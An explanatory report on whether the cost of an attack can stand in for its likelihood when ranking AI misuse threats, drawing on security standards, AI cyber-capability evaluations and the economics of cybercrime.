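# Attacker cost as a stand-in for likelihood when ranking AI misuse threats

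## Cost and likelihood in threat ranking

Threat ranking puts possible attacks in order of priority so that defenders know where to spend money and attention first. AI developers, governments and companies all do some version of it when they consider how people might misuse AI. For example, a planner might have to compare two attacks. In one, a fraudster uses an AI tool to copy someone's voice, phones that person's parents, pretends there has been an accident and asks for money. In the other, a group uses AI to help it break into a power company's computers and black out a city.

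Planners want to know how often each attack will happen and how much damage it will do. Damage is easier to estimate than frequency, since economists can estimate what a day without electricity costs a city. Victims report voice scams to banks and the police, which provides some data on frequency, but blackouts caused by hackers are so rare that past cases give little guidance. Many planners therefore ask what the attacker would need. A voice scam requires a cheap subscription, a short recording and a phone, while a blackout requires skilled people and probably months of work. Because the scam takes less money, skill and time, these planners treat it as more likely.

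Cost is a tempting stand-in for likelihood because people can estimate it. They can look up prices, hire professional testers to attempt a break-in and record the hours, or run an AI system against a replica network and add up the bill. Intent can't be measured this way. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the handbook for evaluators who test IT products under an international certification scheme, warns that motivation rarely yields a probability of attack, except when the attacker is highly motivated or not motivated at all. The annex on motivation in the European Telecommunications Standards Institute's standard *Method and pro forma for Threat, Vulnerability, Risk Analysis (TVRA)* (2025) states more bluntly that there is no probabilistic way to work out what part motivation plays.

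### The basic terms

A *misuse scenario* describes a particular kind of person or group using AI to cause a particular harm. "A lone fraudster clones a voice to get money from the victim's parents" is specific enough for a planner to estimate its cost, but "AI fraud" is too broad. The *threat actor* is the person, group or state that would carry out the attack, here the lone fraudster. The actor may be working for someone else, as when a government pays criminals to break into a foreign company.

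*Attacker cost* is everything an attack requires of the attacker: money, time, skill, equipment, access and exposure to punishment. For the fraudster, the risk of prison may matter more than the price of the software. *Likelihood* is either the number of attacks of a given kind that a planner expects in a year or the chance of at least one. The expected number is the better measure for voice scams, which happen all the time, while the chance of at least one is better for the blackout. *Severity* is the harm that one successful attack does, such as the loss of a family's savings.

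*Expected harm* is likelihood multiplied by severity. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that 5,000 voice scams succeed each year and take $4,000 each, while the chance of a successful blackout attack this year is one in fifty and the damage would be $1 billion. Each scenario has an expected harm of $20 million a year, so the planner should worry about them equally. But this ranking depends on the chance of a successful blackout attack, which nobody can look up. If that chance is really one in ten, the attack's expected harm is $100 million, and if it is one in five hundred, the expected harm is $2 million.

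A *proxy* is a quantity that people can measure and use in place of one they cannot. For example, economists use satellite measurements of city brightness at night as a proxy for economic activity in countries with poor statistics. In threat ranking, planners want to know likelihood and use attacker cost as the proxy. *Uplift* is the increase in an attacker's ability, or the fall in cost, that AI brings compared with working without it. A fraudster who once needed a skilled mimic as an accomplice, and now needs only software, has gained uplift.

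Likelihood can also be judged from evidence other than cost. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, summarises a framework by Josh Goldstein and Girish Sastry for judging how likely people are to misuse an AI system in a given way. Researchers ask whether the system can do the task at all (plausibility), how well it does it (performance), and whether people already use it that way (observed use). Investigators can supply all three kinds of evidence for voice scams, but a planner may have only plausibility and performance for the blackout. A cost estimate is a kind of performance result, since it measures how much money it takes to succeed in a test. It doesn't show whether anyone is attempting the attack.

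### From the work factor to AI evaluation

By 1975, computer security specialists had borrowed the principle of the work factor from physical security, which meant comparing the cost of getting round a protection with the resources of a potential attacker. That cost is sometimes easy to calculate. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. Trying them all is a fair obstacle for someone who must type each guess at a terminal, but it takes half a second on a machine that tries a million a second. However, attackers usually get in by finding a mistake in the design or waiting for a hardware fault, and specialists already knew that nobody could reliably estimate how long that would take. A designer could also use the work factor only to judge whether a given attacker was able to get in, not how often one would try.

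Engineering standards later scored attacks by the effort they require. Under the Common Criteria method, an evaluator rates the time, expertise, inside knowledge of the product, access and equipment an attack needs, then adds up the points. The total places the attack on a scale of "attack potential", which the evaluator uses to decide which attackers the product can withstand. The method's handbook cautions that the point values have no mathematical proof behind them and may need adjusting to the technology.

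EVITA's *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks based on dark-side scenarios* (2009) sets out the step from effort to likelihood unusually openly. EVITA was a European project on the security of car electronics, and its members included BMW, Fujitsu and several research institutes. Its engineers cautiously assumed that someone will certainly attempt any attack that is possible and brings even a small benefit. Likelihood then depends on whether the attempt succeeds, which depends on whether the attacker's abilities exceed what the system can resist. The engineers gave easy attacks a high probability because many people could carry them out, and hard attacks a low one because few could.

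The claim that fewer people can carry out harder attacks is close to a truism. The claim that someone will always try deserves less trust. It is a sensible safety margin for a car designer, who at worst protects the car more than necessary, but it is harmful for a planner who has to choose between threats. It treats a fraudster after a few thousand dollars and a group that would black out a city as equally certain to act, which removes part of the difference the planner is trying to find. EVITA is also inconsistent about what the number means. It introduces the number as the chance that an attack succeeds once launched, then labels the final five-point scale as the relative likelihood of attack.

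The approach still spread in the car industry. Czekster (2025) reports in *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* that EVITA's engineers built on the Common Criteria methodology, and that their work heavily influenced two later methods, HEAVENS and SAE J3061. The standard ISO/SAE 21434 has since replaced SAE J3061. Another method, from 2015, combined EVITA with ETSI's method. Because much of the idea was passed from one method to another, agreement among them is weak evidence that effort predicts attacks.

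ETSI's 2025 method reintroduces motivation. The analyst rates the attacker's capability and motivation separately, combines them into a threat level, and uses that level and the effort score to determine the likelihood of attack. Risk is then likelihood times impact. The method therefore does not assume that someone will always try, but it relies on the analyst's judgement because there is no probabilistic way to handle motivation. ETSI also requires analysts to set the effort scores aside when a new kind of attack, such as the use of quantum computers to break much current encryption, could arrive before a system's owners have time to replace its protection. Otherwise, an attack that will take years to develop would be rated unlikely until it was too late to respond.

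AI evaluators began to consider attacker cost because their tests produced scores on hacking exercises, and defenders could not tell from a score what to do. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that the main danger of advanced AI in cybersecurity is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to require a lot of time, money or skill. Finding an unknown software flaw, for example, can take an expert months, and such stages have limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups.

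Their proposal resembles the way statisticians track inflation. They used more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to assemble a "basket" of typical attacks, identified the stages that are hardest for the attacker, and designed tests of how far an AI model lowers the cost of each. The results feed into a single "cost differential score" for the model. They wrote that such results could show when an AI system will affect the cost of attacks "and potentially incidence", which leaves open the link between cost and likelihood that EVITA's engineers assumed.

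By 2026 evaluators were routinely reporting costs in dollars. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which covers AI agents that attack computer systems and agents that defend them, caps the spending on each run and counts a run that exceeds the cap as a failure. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) reports successful exploits per $1,000, where an exploit is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to break into a system. With GLM-5.3, a model whose files anyone can download, the agents exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 869 test cases at an average of $20.91 a case. This gave 8.64 successes per $1,000, compared with 4.19 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

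These are the cleanest cost figures in the field, but they cover only part of attacker cost as defined above. *Beyond Success Rate* counts model use and paid lookups in outside databases, but not servers or human analysts' time. Its totals also leave out the risk of arrest, which doesn't arise in a test environment.

### Three questions inside the word "cost"

People who rank threats by cost may be asking how expensive an attack is, how much cheaper AI makes it, or whether AI has put it within reach of people who could not afford it before. The top-ranked threat can depend on which question they ask. The table adds a third scenario, a break-in at a small firm that runs unusual software. All figures in the table are invented for illustration.

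| Scenario | Cost without AI | Cost with AI | Most that interested attackers can spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned-voice scam | $200 | $50 | $500 |
| Break-in at a small firm with unusual software | $20,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Blackout through a power company | $5 million | $250,000 | $20 million |

Ranking the threats by cost, cheapest first, puts the scam at the top. Ranking them by how much AI reduces the cost puts the blackout first, because AI cuts its cost by a factor of 20, compared with 10 for the break-in and 4 for the scam. But only the break-in has become affordable to attackers who couldn't pay for it before. Fraudsters and the groups that want a blackout could already afford their attacks.

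Price bears on how exposed people are today, whatever part AI plays. It is what effort scores and dollars per exploit measure.

The fall in price shows AI's own contribution, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether a new model calls for extra safeguards. The cost differential score that Rodriguez and colleagues proposed is a measure of this kind, because it compares the cost of a task done with AI to the cost of the same task done by people or with ordinary tools. A large fall may not lead to more attacks, as in the invented example, where lack of money was never what held the blackout group back.

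Whether an attack is within reach depends on the attacker's budget and the target's value as much as on the attack's cost. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that developing an exploit carries fixed costs that are mostly the same whether the software has a thousand users or a hundred million, so attackers have concentrated on popular systems, where the return justifies the expense. When AI lowers the fixed cost, the many small and badly maintained systems that were not worth attacking become worthwhile targets. A planner who looked only at past attacks would have rated those systems as safe.

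A single figure can also hide whether AI has brought in new attackers or made existing ones faster. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines volume uplift as the number of attempts per actor times the number of actors with AI, divided by the same product without it. Suppose ten gangs make 20 attempts each, and AI turns that into fifteen gangs making 40 each. The total goes from 200 to 600, so the volume uplift is 3. It would also be 3 if the original ten gangs alone made 60 attempts each. The two cases need different defences, because slowing down known gangs does little about newcomers. Rodriguez and colleagues draw a similar line between capability uplift, which lets more actors launch sophisticated attacks, and throughput uplift, which adds speed and scale. They judged that AI in early 2025 mainly offered throughput, based on a test in which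 Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges. Models have improved too much since then for that result to settle the matter today.

An attacker's reach can affect severity as well as likelihood. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses the term target uplift for cases where AI lets a gang that used to attack small victims move on to larger, richer and perhaps better-defended ones. The paper found no simple equation for this, so it modelled the same ransomware attack on a small and a large enterprise at different levels of AI capability. ETSI's guidance that AI can raise the likelihood of a successful attack but is unlikely to change its impact holds for a fixed target. A gang that moves from a dental practice to a hospital chain does more harm with each success, and a planner who adjusts only the likelihood will miss the added harm.

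### The order of the work

Ranking threats by attacker cost takes several steps, and the early ones decide how much weight the later ones can bear.

1. Check whether a cheaper attack would also be a likelier one in the case at hand. For some kinds of attack, price is not what holds people back.
2. Measure the cost, including the parts that do not appear on a bill, such as skill and the risk of arrest.
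3. Compare the estimates with recorded attacks, to see whether the cheap ones were in fact the common ones.
4. Allow for attackers who switch to another method or target when defenders make the first one harder.
5. Look for attacks whose cost could fall suddenly, for instance because someone releases a tool that does the hard part.
6. Treat rare and determined actors separately, above all those who seek biological weapons.
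7. Combine the likelihood estimates with severity to produce the priority list, allowing for differences in how many people could carry out each attack and how many of them would choose to.

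## When a cheaper attack is a likelier attack

Whether a lower price makes an attack more likely depends on the choice that each potential attacker faces.

### The attacker's decision

Economists since Gary Becker, who published his model of crime in 1968, have treated an offence as a choice among options. A person attacks if doing so is worth more to them than the best other use of their time and money:

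chance of success × gain − cost − chance of punishment × penalty > value of the best alternative

Suppose, using invented figures, that one in ten calls by the fraudster with the cloned voice works and brings in $4,000, so the expected gain is $400 a call. Each call costs $50 in software and time. One call in 500 ends in a conviction that the fraudster would pay $50,000 to avoid, so the expected punishment is equivalent to losing $100 a call. That leaves an expected profit of $250, so the fraudster makes the call if the best alternative use of the same time would earn less than that.

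The rule lists punishment separately, although it is part of attacker cost, because most cost estimates leave it out. Every figure in the rule is what the attacker believes, and the attacker may be wrong.

The alternative to an attack can be lawful work. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026), on schemes that pay outsiders to report software flaws, cites evidence that underground markets pay about as much for exploits as legitimate buyers, or more. Crime and lawful security work therefore compete for people who are good at finding flaws.

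Cost therefore matters only in comparison with gain. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) uses a simpler rule, without punishment or alternatives, in which attacking pays as long as the benefit times the chance of getting past the defender exceeds the cost. Defenders can therefore make an attack unprofitable by blocking more than 1 − cost/benefit of attempts. If an attack costs $100, they have to block more than 90% of attempts when success brings in $1,000, but only just over half when it brings in $200.

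### From one attacker to a pool

Planners need the number of attacks, not one person's choice. The *actor pool* is the number of people or groups who might consider a given attack. If each attacks at most once a year, then:

attacks expected in a year = pool size × share of the pool whose net gain exceeds the cost

If attackers make several attempts each, the planner multiplies by the number of attempts. *Willingness* is the share of people able to carry out the attack who would choose to. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), a model of attacks on mobile networks, applies the same test to each type of attacker. A type attacks only if its payoff exceeds the fixed cost of developing the attack plus the expected cost of being identified. Any defence that lowers the yield of existing attack routes can therefore shrink the set of active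 attackers but never enlarge it.

If attackers decide independently and the expected number of attacks is λ, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − e^−λ, where e is about 2.718. Suppose, again with invented figures, that four groups could black out a city and each has a 0.5% chance of doing it this year. Then λ is 0.02 and the chance of at least one blackout is 1.98%. The chance is 63% when λ is 1 and 95% when λ is 3.

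The formula fails when attackers copy each other. If ten attacks happen together once a decade, the average is still one a year, but the chance of at least one attack in a given year is only 10%.

### When the two rankings agree

The decision rule can be rearranged so that cost stands alone. Each actor then has a maximum price, which is the expected gain minus the expected punishment minus the value of the alternative, and attacks if the cost is below it. As the cost rises, fewer people have a maximum price above it. So if two attacks have pools of the same size with the same spread of maximum prices, the cheaper attack will happen at least as often. This requires five things:

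- The expected gains are equal, including the chance of success.
- The pools are the same size.
- The expected punishments are equal.
- The attackers have the same alternatives.
- The cost figures include everything the attack takes.

The table uses invented figures to show a case in which cheaper attacks are likelier, but only up to a point. Each of four separate groups of 1,000 fraudsters knows one method. Within each group, the amount members could earn elsewhere in the same time is spread evenly from nothing to $500. The expected punishment is always $100.

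| Method | Cost | Expected gain | Left after cost and punishment | Fraudsters who attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice | $50 | $600 | $450 | 900 |
| Hired callers | $200 | $600 | $300 | 600 |
| Custom fake video | $400 | $600 | $100 | 200 |
| Fake prize message | $20 | $150 | $30 | 60 |

Among the methods that bring in $600, the cheaper ones are likelier. The fake prize message is the cheapest method of all, so a planner who ranked by cost would put it at the top, but it is the rarest because only fraudsters with almost no better options would use it.

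The comparison can be just as wrong when the other conditions fail. If only 50 people knew the cloned-voice method, there would be 45 such attacks, fewer than with the custom video. If the $50 figure left out the $420 paid to someone to receive the stolen money in their bank account, the true cost would be $470 and only 60 of the 1,000 would go ahead.

The five equalities only need to hold roughly, as they do when a planner compares several ways for the same kind of criminal to get into the same kind of account. Ranking by cost is most useful for comparisons like these. A voice scam and a blackout differ in gain, pool, punishment and alternatives, so the difference in their costs is weak evidence of which is more likely.

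### How many more attacks a lower price brings

Even where cost ranks threats correctly, it doesn't show how much the number of attacks will change when AI makes an attack cheaper. That depends on *cost elasticity*, or how strongly the number of attacks responds to their cost. If the elasticity is constant, a fall in cost multiplies the number of attacks by (old cost ÷ new cost) raised to the power of the elasticity. A tenfold fall in cost therefore multiplies attacks by about 1.6 if the elasticity is 0.2, by 10 if it is 1, and by 100 if it is 2. A planner who doesn't know where in this range the elasticity lies could misestimate the number of attacks by a factor of more than 60.

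Elasticity changes with the price. In the invented example, cutting the cost of the custom video from $400 to $40 would raise the number of attackers from 200 to 920, an elasticity of about 0.7. Cutting the cloned voice from $50 to $5 would raise the number only from 900 to 990, because nearly everyone who wanted to use it could already afford it. Cutting another method from $490 to $49 would raise the number from 20 to 902, an elasticity of about 1.7. The largest jumps come when the old price was just above what most of the pool would pay. Very cheap attacks can still become more common if each attacker makes more attempts.

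The closest thing to a measurement comes from lawful work. Google raised its rewards for reported flaws in July 2024, by about 200% in the top tier. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, found that Google then received about 13 more flaws a month. That is a rise of about 37%, an elasticity of about 0.2 for all flaws and more for the most valuable ones. The evidence that the raise caused the increase in the total was not conclusive. The number of newcomers did not rise, although a few very productive ones joined. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* also relies on an earlier low estimate of the elasticity, by Sridhar and Ng, and takes it to mean that reputation matters more to security researchers than the bounty.

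This evidence should not be used to estimate how much crime responds to cost, because it covers people who break no law and a rise in pay, at most a tripling, rather than a fall in cost. But it does give a reason to doubt that a tenfold fall in price must bring ten times as many attacks. The number of attacks can even fall, as it did for one class of espionage actor using current AI in the model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Early evidence on criminals is also mixed. *The Sutton effect*, on net.wars, describes work by Ben Collier, Jack Hughes and Daniel Thomas, which found that AI coding tools had so far made little difference to the cybercrime business.

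### Why most possible attacks never happen

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, is about why some attacks that look cheap and profitable hardly ever occur. One survey had found that 90% of people reused passwords across accounts and that 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet estimates of the share of users who had an account hijacked each year were below 5%. If cheap attacks were always likely, far more of these people would have had their accounts hijacked.

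Florêncio and Herley pointed out that there are far too few attackers to study each of the internet's two billion users. Security specialists usually pictured one attacker looking for one victim's weakest point, which therefore can't describe the whole internet. Most attackers choose a method and try it on many people. They profit only if the gains from the few successes, after banks have stopped some of the fraud, exceed the cost of trying everyone.

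The full paper, which appeared in Schneier's collection *Economics of Information Security and Privacy III* (2013), uses illustrative figures to show how quickly the profit disappears. Suppose 1% of people use their dog's name as their bank password, and software can find the dog's name online for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. An attacker then gets into one account for every million people targeted. If 100 attackers try this, they all get into the same accounts and have to share the money. If each account is worth $100, each attacker makes, on average, one ten-thousandth of a cent per person targeted.

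Florêncio and Herley gave five reasons why a workable attack may not be profitable: too few people fall for it, the average victim has too little to take, rival attackers reach the same victims, another attack pays better, or the bank catches the fraud. For example, researchers found a way to use a stolen European payment card without its PIN, but thieves had little reason to use it because cards issued in the United States also worked in Europe and had no PIN.

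In Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, the obstacle to robbing bank accounts is recruiting money mules, who receive a stolen transfer and send it on in a form that the bank can't reverse. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers before the bank starts to cancel them. Halving the cost of stealing passwords would do little to increase thefts, since criminals already have more passwords than they can use.

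Benchmarks such as *DoGNAVY-Exploit* give the AI system a program with a flaw to exploit, so the price per success leaves out the cost of finding a suitable victim and turning access into money.

Florêncio and Herley explained why harm was rarer than expected, but they did not have attackers' accounts to check their explanation against. They also left out attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, and those who want one particular victim. Some of the costs they relied on can also fall. AI can read a million public profiles far more cheaply than a person can, although it doesn't change how many people use their dog's name as a password or how well banks spot suspicious transfers.

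### Attacks on everyone and attacks on someone

An attacker can reach Florêncio and Herley's crowd at low cost only if he doesn't have to spend time on each person. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) builds a theory on the difference between scalable and targeted attacks. The cost of a *scalable attack*, such as spam, hardly rises with the number of victims. A targeted attack takes some effort for each victim, so doubling the number of victims doubles the cost.

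Herley's example is a real spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, it also cost $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who spent an hour on each victim, at minimum wage, would reach 386 people. In one experiment, 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% fell for one tailored to them. But 4.5 times the success rate can't make up for reaching about 900,000 times fewer people.

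The targeted attacker therefore needs victims who are worth much more than average, and a way to identify them. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* notes that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, because a few very rich people pull the average up. Most people are not worth an hour of a criminal's time, even if their passwords are weak.

Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* shows that attacking everybody is profitable only if the share of people who would yield money exceeds the cost of one attack divided by what a successful attack takes in. With invented figures, a scam that costs $10 per person approached and takes $1,000 from each victim is profitable if more than 1% of people fall for it. If AI handled the conversation for $1, the threshold would fall to 0.1%. The paper also explains why the scam emails tell a far-fetched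 story. Each reply takes the scammer hours of correspondence, and an absurd story drives away sceptical readers before they reply.

When attacking everyone isn't profitable, the criminal has to choose targets. In Herley's example, one person in 100,000 is worth attacking and the criminal needs one success in every ten attempts. That requires a sign about 10,000 times more common among good targets than among everyone else. With Herley's illustrative selection method, the criminal would attack fewer than 1% of the good targets.

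AI weakens the distinction between the two kinds of attack. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models can tailor an attack to each user. It found that some of the attacks it studied were still too expensive to use widely in 2025, but model prices have fallen a lot since. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that attackers who hand an attack to an AI system need to spend much less time supervising it.

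By Herley's numbers, $2,800 reaches 386 people when each tailored approach costs an hour's wages. If each cost one cent, the same money would reach 280,000. His reason for expecting targeted attacks to be rare would then no longer apply to most people, and their remaining protection would be the difficulty of getting the money out.

### How much security stops a thief

Schechter and Smith had already used the attacker's profit to decide how secure a system needs to be. In *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (2003), they studied thieves who find an unknown flaw in widely used software and use it to rob the organisations that run it. Such a thief can rob one victim after another until someone discovers the flaw and the manufacturer fixes it. If all the victims are alike, the flaw is worth:

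(chance of success × loot − chance of conviction × penalty) ÷ chance that each theft exposes the flaw

Suppose, with invented figures, that half of a thief's attempts succeed and bring in $20,000, and that each attempt carries a 1% chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $200,000. Each attempt is then worth $8,000 on average. If each also has a 10% chance of exposing the flaw it relies on, the thief can expect to make ten attempts, so the flaw is worth $80,000 and spending $60,000 to find it makes sense. If defenders double the chance of exposure to 20%, the flaw is worth only $40,000 and is no longer worth finding. Finding it still costs $60,000, so a ranking based on cost would not reflect the improvement.

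The formula also shows why a thief may attack a small organisation even if breaking into it alone would cost more than it has to lose. The thief spreads the cost of finding a software flaw over every organisation that uses the software, so a planner who compares the whole cost with one victim's losses will underestimate the threat.

A thief can also automate the theft and rob many victims before the manufacturer can fix the flaw. Schechter and Smith assumed that a thief who is caught loses everything, so the thief stops when the extra loot no longer justifies the extra risk. If each additional victim adds one percentage point to the risk of being caught, the best number of victims is about 50, and if each adds a tenth of a point, it is about 500. Organisations with identical defences add little risk, since a method that gets past one will get past the rest. Sharing information about attacks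 and using varied defences make the thief stop sooner.

### Do attackers really follow the money?

Schechter and Smith assumed that thieves would not launch an attack they expected to lose money on. This assumption is weaker than assuming that thieves calculate well, because it allows them to be badly wrong about what they will earn.

An attack can be common without being profitable if enough people believe that it pays. In *A Profitless Endeavor*, Herley and Florêncio (2008) compared phishing to fishing in waters open to everyone. People take up phishing as long as it pays better than other work, which drives the average phisher's income down to what they could earn elsewhere. In other open industries, people carry on even when they could do better elsewhere, because they are attached to the work, like to gamble or have poor information. Herley and Florêncio saw no such attachment among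 phishers, but they thought that exaggerated stories of easy money kept newcomers arriving, and that public estimates of phishing losses could be fifty times too high.

In their model, more attacks also don't necessarily mean more harm. A cheaper method attracts more phishers, but they compete for a limited amount of money, and each one leaves less for the next by taking money and making victims warier. As an invented example, suppose an hour of phishing earns 10 minus E dollars, where E is the total effort in millions of hours. If an hour costs the phisher $4, people join until E is 6, and they steal $24 million in all. If the cost falls to $2, E rises to 8, but the total stolen falls to $16 million.

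This happens only when the pool of victims is already overfished. If the cost started at $8 and fell to $6, E would rise from 2 to 4 and the loot from $16 million to $24 million. Both attacks and losses can therefore rise when AI opens up victims whom nobody was robbing before.

The assumption fails altogether for attackers who don't want money. Schechter and Smith noted that terrorists gain from the damage itself and probably feel they have less to lose if caught. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) similarly contrasts criminals, who prefer many poorly defended targets, with states preparing to disrupt a rival's financial system, which hardly care about cost. High costs keep most attackers away from the best-defended shared systems, but not the ones who would do the most damage there. A long record of ordinary cybercrime therefore gives little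 information about how likely they are to attack.

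## Measuring what an attack costs

For attackers who respond to cost, a planner needs a cost estimate that covers everything the attack requires. The planner first describes the attack precisely, then splits it into stages and estimates the cost of each one with whichever method suits it.

### Fixing the actor, the goal and the target

The cost of an attack depends on who carries it out. An employee of a power company already has a pass, a login and some knowledge of the control room, which an outsider might spend months obtaining. The attacker's goal matters as much. Reading the company's email is far easier than switching off its substations, so a planner who uses the cost of a break-in to estimate the cost of a blackout will get a figure that is much too low. The cost also depends on the target, which determines the defences the attacker meets.

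Professional testers set the same conditions before they start. In Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, a set of hacking tests for AI models, each challenge specifies a real system (such as a phone or a database), an objective (such as reading its messages), and the access, tools and information the model starts with. Adding a browser extension or switching on one service can open or close a route to the objective, so a cost measured on one version of a system may be wrong for the next.

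### Stages and the bottleneck

Security analysts often split an intrusion into seven stages, following a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The stages are reconnaissance (studying the target), weaponisation (building the malicious tool), delivery, exploitation (using a flaw to get in), installation (making the foothold last), command and control (directing the hacked machine from outside) and actions on objectives (stealing, spying or destroying). A voice scam can be split up in the same way, though it has different stages, such as finding a recording, making the call and moving the money.

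The *bottleneck* is the stage hardest for the attacker, which therefore determines whether the attack happens. To find bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat thirteen famous attacks, including the one on Ukraine's power grid in 2015. The experts estimated the days of work and direct expenses for each stage, assuming a Google security expert of middling skill did the work without AI. The researchers priced the work at $500,000 a year and counted any stage that made up at least 10% of the attack's total cost as a bottleneck.

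| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3% | $8,300 |

One espionage campaign, which went through the software company SolarWinds, accounts for most of the $525,000. Without it, the average for actions on objectives is $16,500.

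Each stage's share of the total cost limits how much AI can save by automating that stage alone. If AI did all the weaponisation for free, the average attack would cost 36% less. To make the attack ten times cheaper, AI would have to do the five most expensive stages for free. A model that excels at one kind of hacking test may therefore barely change the cost of a whole attack for a team that could do the work without it.

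Installation took only 3% of the experts' resources, but a novice who can't do it can't complete the attack. The 10% rule identifies the stages where experts spend most, while a planner worried about novices needs to know where novices fail. In bank fraud, they may fail at recruiting money mules, which no hacking test covers.

Planners also need to combine the estimates for each stage of an attack. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) describes two rules for this from the EVITA car project. If an attack needs every one of several steps, it is as feasible as the hardest of them. If any one of the steps would do, it is as feasible as the easiest. The rule for required steps makes long attacks look too easy. For example, if three required steps each succeed half the time, the rule gives the attack a 50% chance, although only one attempt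 in eight would get through all three. Monetary costs are simpler to combine. Planners should add up the costs of the required steps on each route and then take the cheapest complete route.

There are four main ways to price a stage, and a single attack may call for more than one of them.

| Method | Result | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Effort score | Points for time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment | Stages that need physical access or inside knowledge |
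| Expected cost per success | Dollars per successful attempt | Stages that software can try again and again |
| Cost differential | How much AI lowers the cost | Judging what a new model adds |
| Market price | Dollars for a ready-made tool | Stages that attackers can pay others to do |

### Effort scores

The effort score that ETSI took over from the Common Criteria has five factors. The table gives the two ends of each scale.

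| Factor | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A day or less: 0 | More than six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Several kinds of expert: 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Critical secrets: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access: 0 | A month's access or more: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Several kinds made to order: 9 |

If the window is too short for the attack to work, for example when an attack on a key takes two weeks and the key changes every week, the analyst adds 999 points, which rules the attack out. Otherwise the total puts the attack in one of five classes: basic (up to 9 points), enhanced-basic (10 to 13), moderate (14 to 19), high (20 to 24) or beyond high.

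ETSI's analysts rate motivation separately from this sum, on a five-step scale from "indifferent" to "focused", partly by asking what would deter the attacker. The threat of prison may deter someone who is merely curious, but probably not someone with a real interest in the target. The analysts use one grid to combine motivation and capability into a threat level from negligible to critical, and another to combine that level with the effort class into a likelihood from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

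The grids can give very different attacks the same likelihood, as two invented cases show. In the first, an opportunist with few resources breaks into a small firm, which takes two weeks (2 points) and a proficient attacker (3). The total of 5 is rated basic and the threat level is negligible, so the likelihood is "possible". In the second, a committed and formidable state group plans a blackout, which needs more than six months (19), several kinds of expert (8), sensitive inside knowledge (7), a few weeks' access (4) and specialised equipment (4). The total of 42 is rated beyond high and the threat level is critical, so the likelihood is again "possible".

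The grids leave out the number of potential attackers, so the two attacks get the same label even if there are 10,000 such opportunists and only four such groups. ETSI then reduces the five labels to three numbers, with "likely" and "very likely" both counting as 3. These numbers can sort threats roughly, but they can't give the expected number of attacks a year.

AI changes the score mainly through time and expertise. Suppose, again with invented scores, that an attack takes an expert (6) three months (10), with restricted documents (3) and less than a day's access (1). The total of 20 is high, so at a moderate threat level the attack is rated "unlikely". If AI lets a proficient attacker do it in a week, the total falls to 8 and the rating becomes "very likely". An analyst who also raises the attacker's capability rating because of the same AI counts the AI's effect twice.

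In its advice on AI, however, ETSI tells analysts to treat the work of developing training data and applying it to the target as made-to-order equipment, which adds 7 points. That would raise the example's score back to 15 and lower its likelihood to "possible". The advice makes sense for an attacker who trains a special-purpose system, but one who rents a general model needs no such equipment.

ETSI also asks analysts to consider what happens once a flaw becomes public, since later attackers can skip the search for it. Such an attack is worth scoring twice, once for the attacker who has to find the flaw and once for those who come later.

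#### The criticism from car security

Car engineers have complained that fixed scores give wrong results outside the office networks security specialists developed them for. The car standard ISO/SAE 21434 lets engineers rate an attack's feasibility by an effort score, by a formula for how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw, or by how far away the attacker can be. On the distance scale, attacks over a network rate "high" and attacks that need physical contact rate "very low".

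*PSP Framework* (Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of reprogramming engine controllers, which is common even though it is usually done by hand. Owners pay for it to get more power or lower running costs, so the tamperer has unlimited time and unrestricted access. The distance scale still rates the attack "very low", and the standard's table of protection levels limits physical attacks to the lower two of its four levels. Oberti and colleagues consider all three of the standard's ratings misleading in this case.

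The effort score is easier to correct than the distance scale, because much of the error disappears once the analyst specifies who the attacker is. A stranger would have trouble getting at the engine, but the owner has the car in the garage and should score 0 for access. The distance scale can't be corrected this way because distance is its only input.

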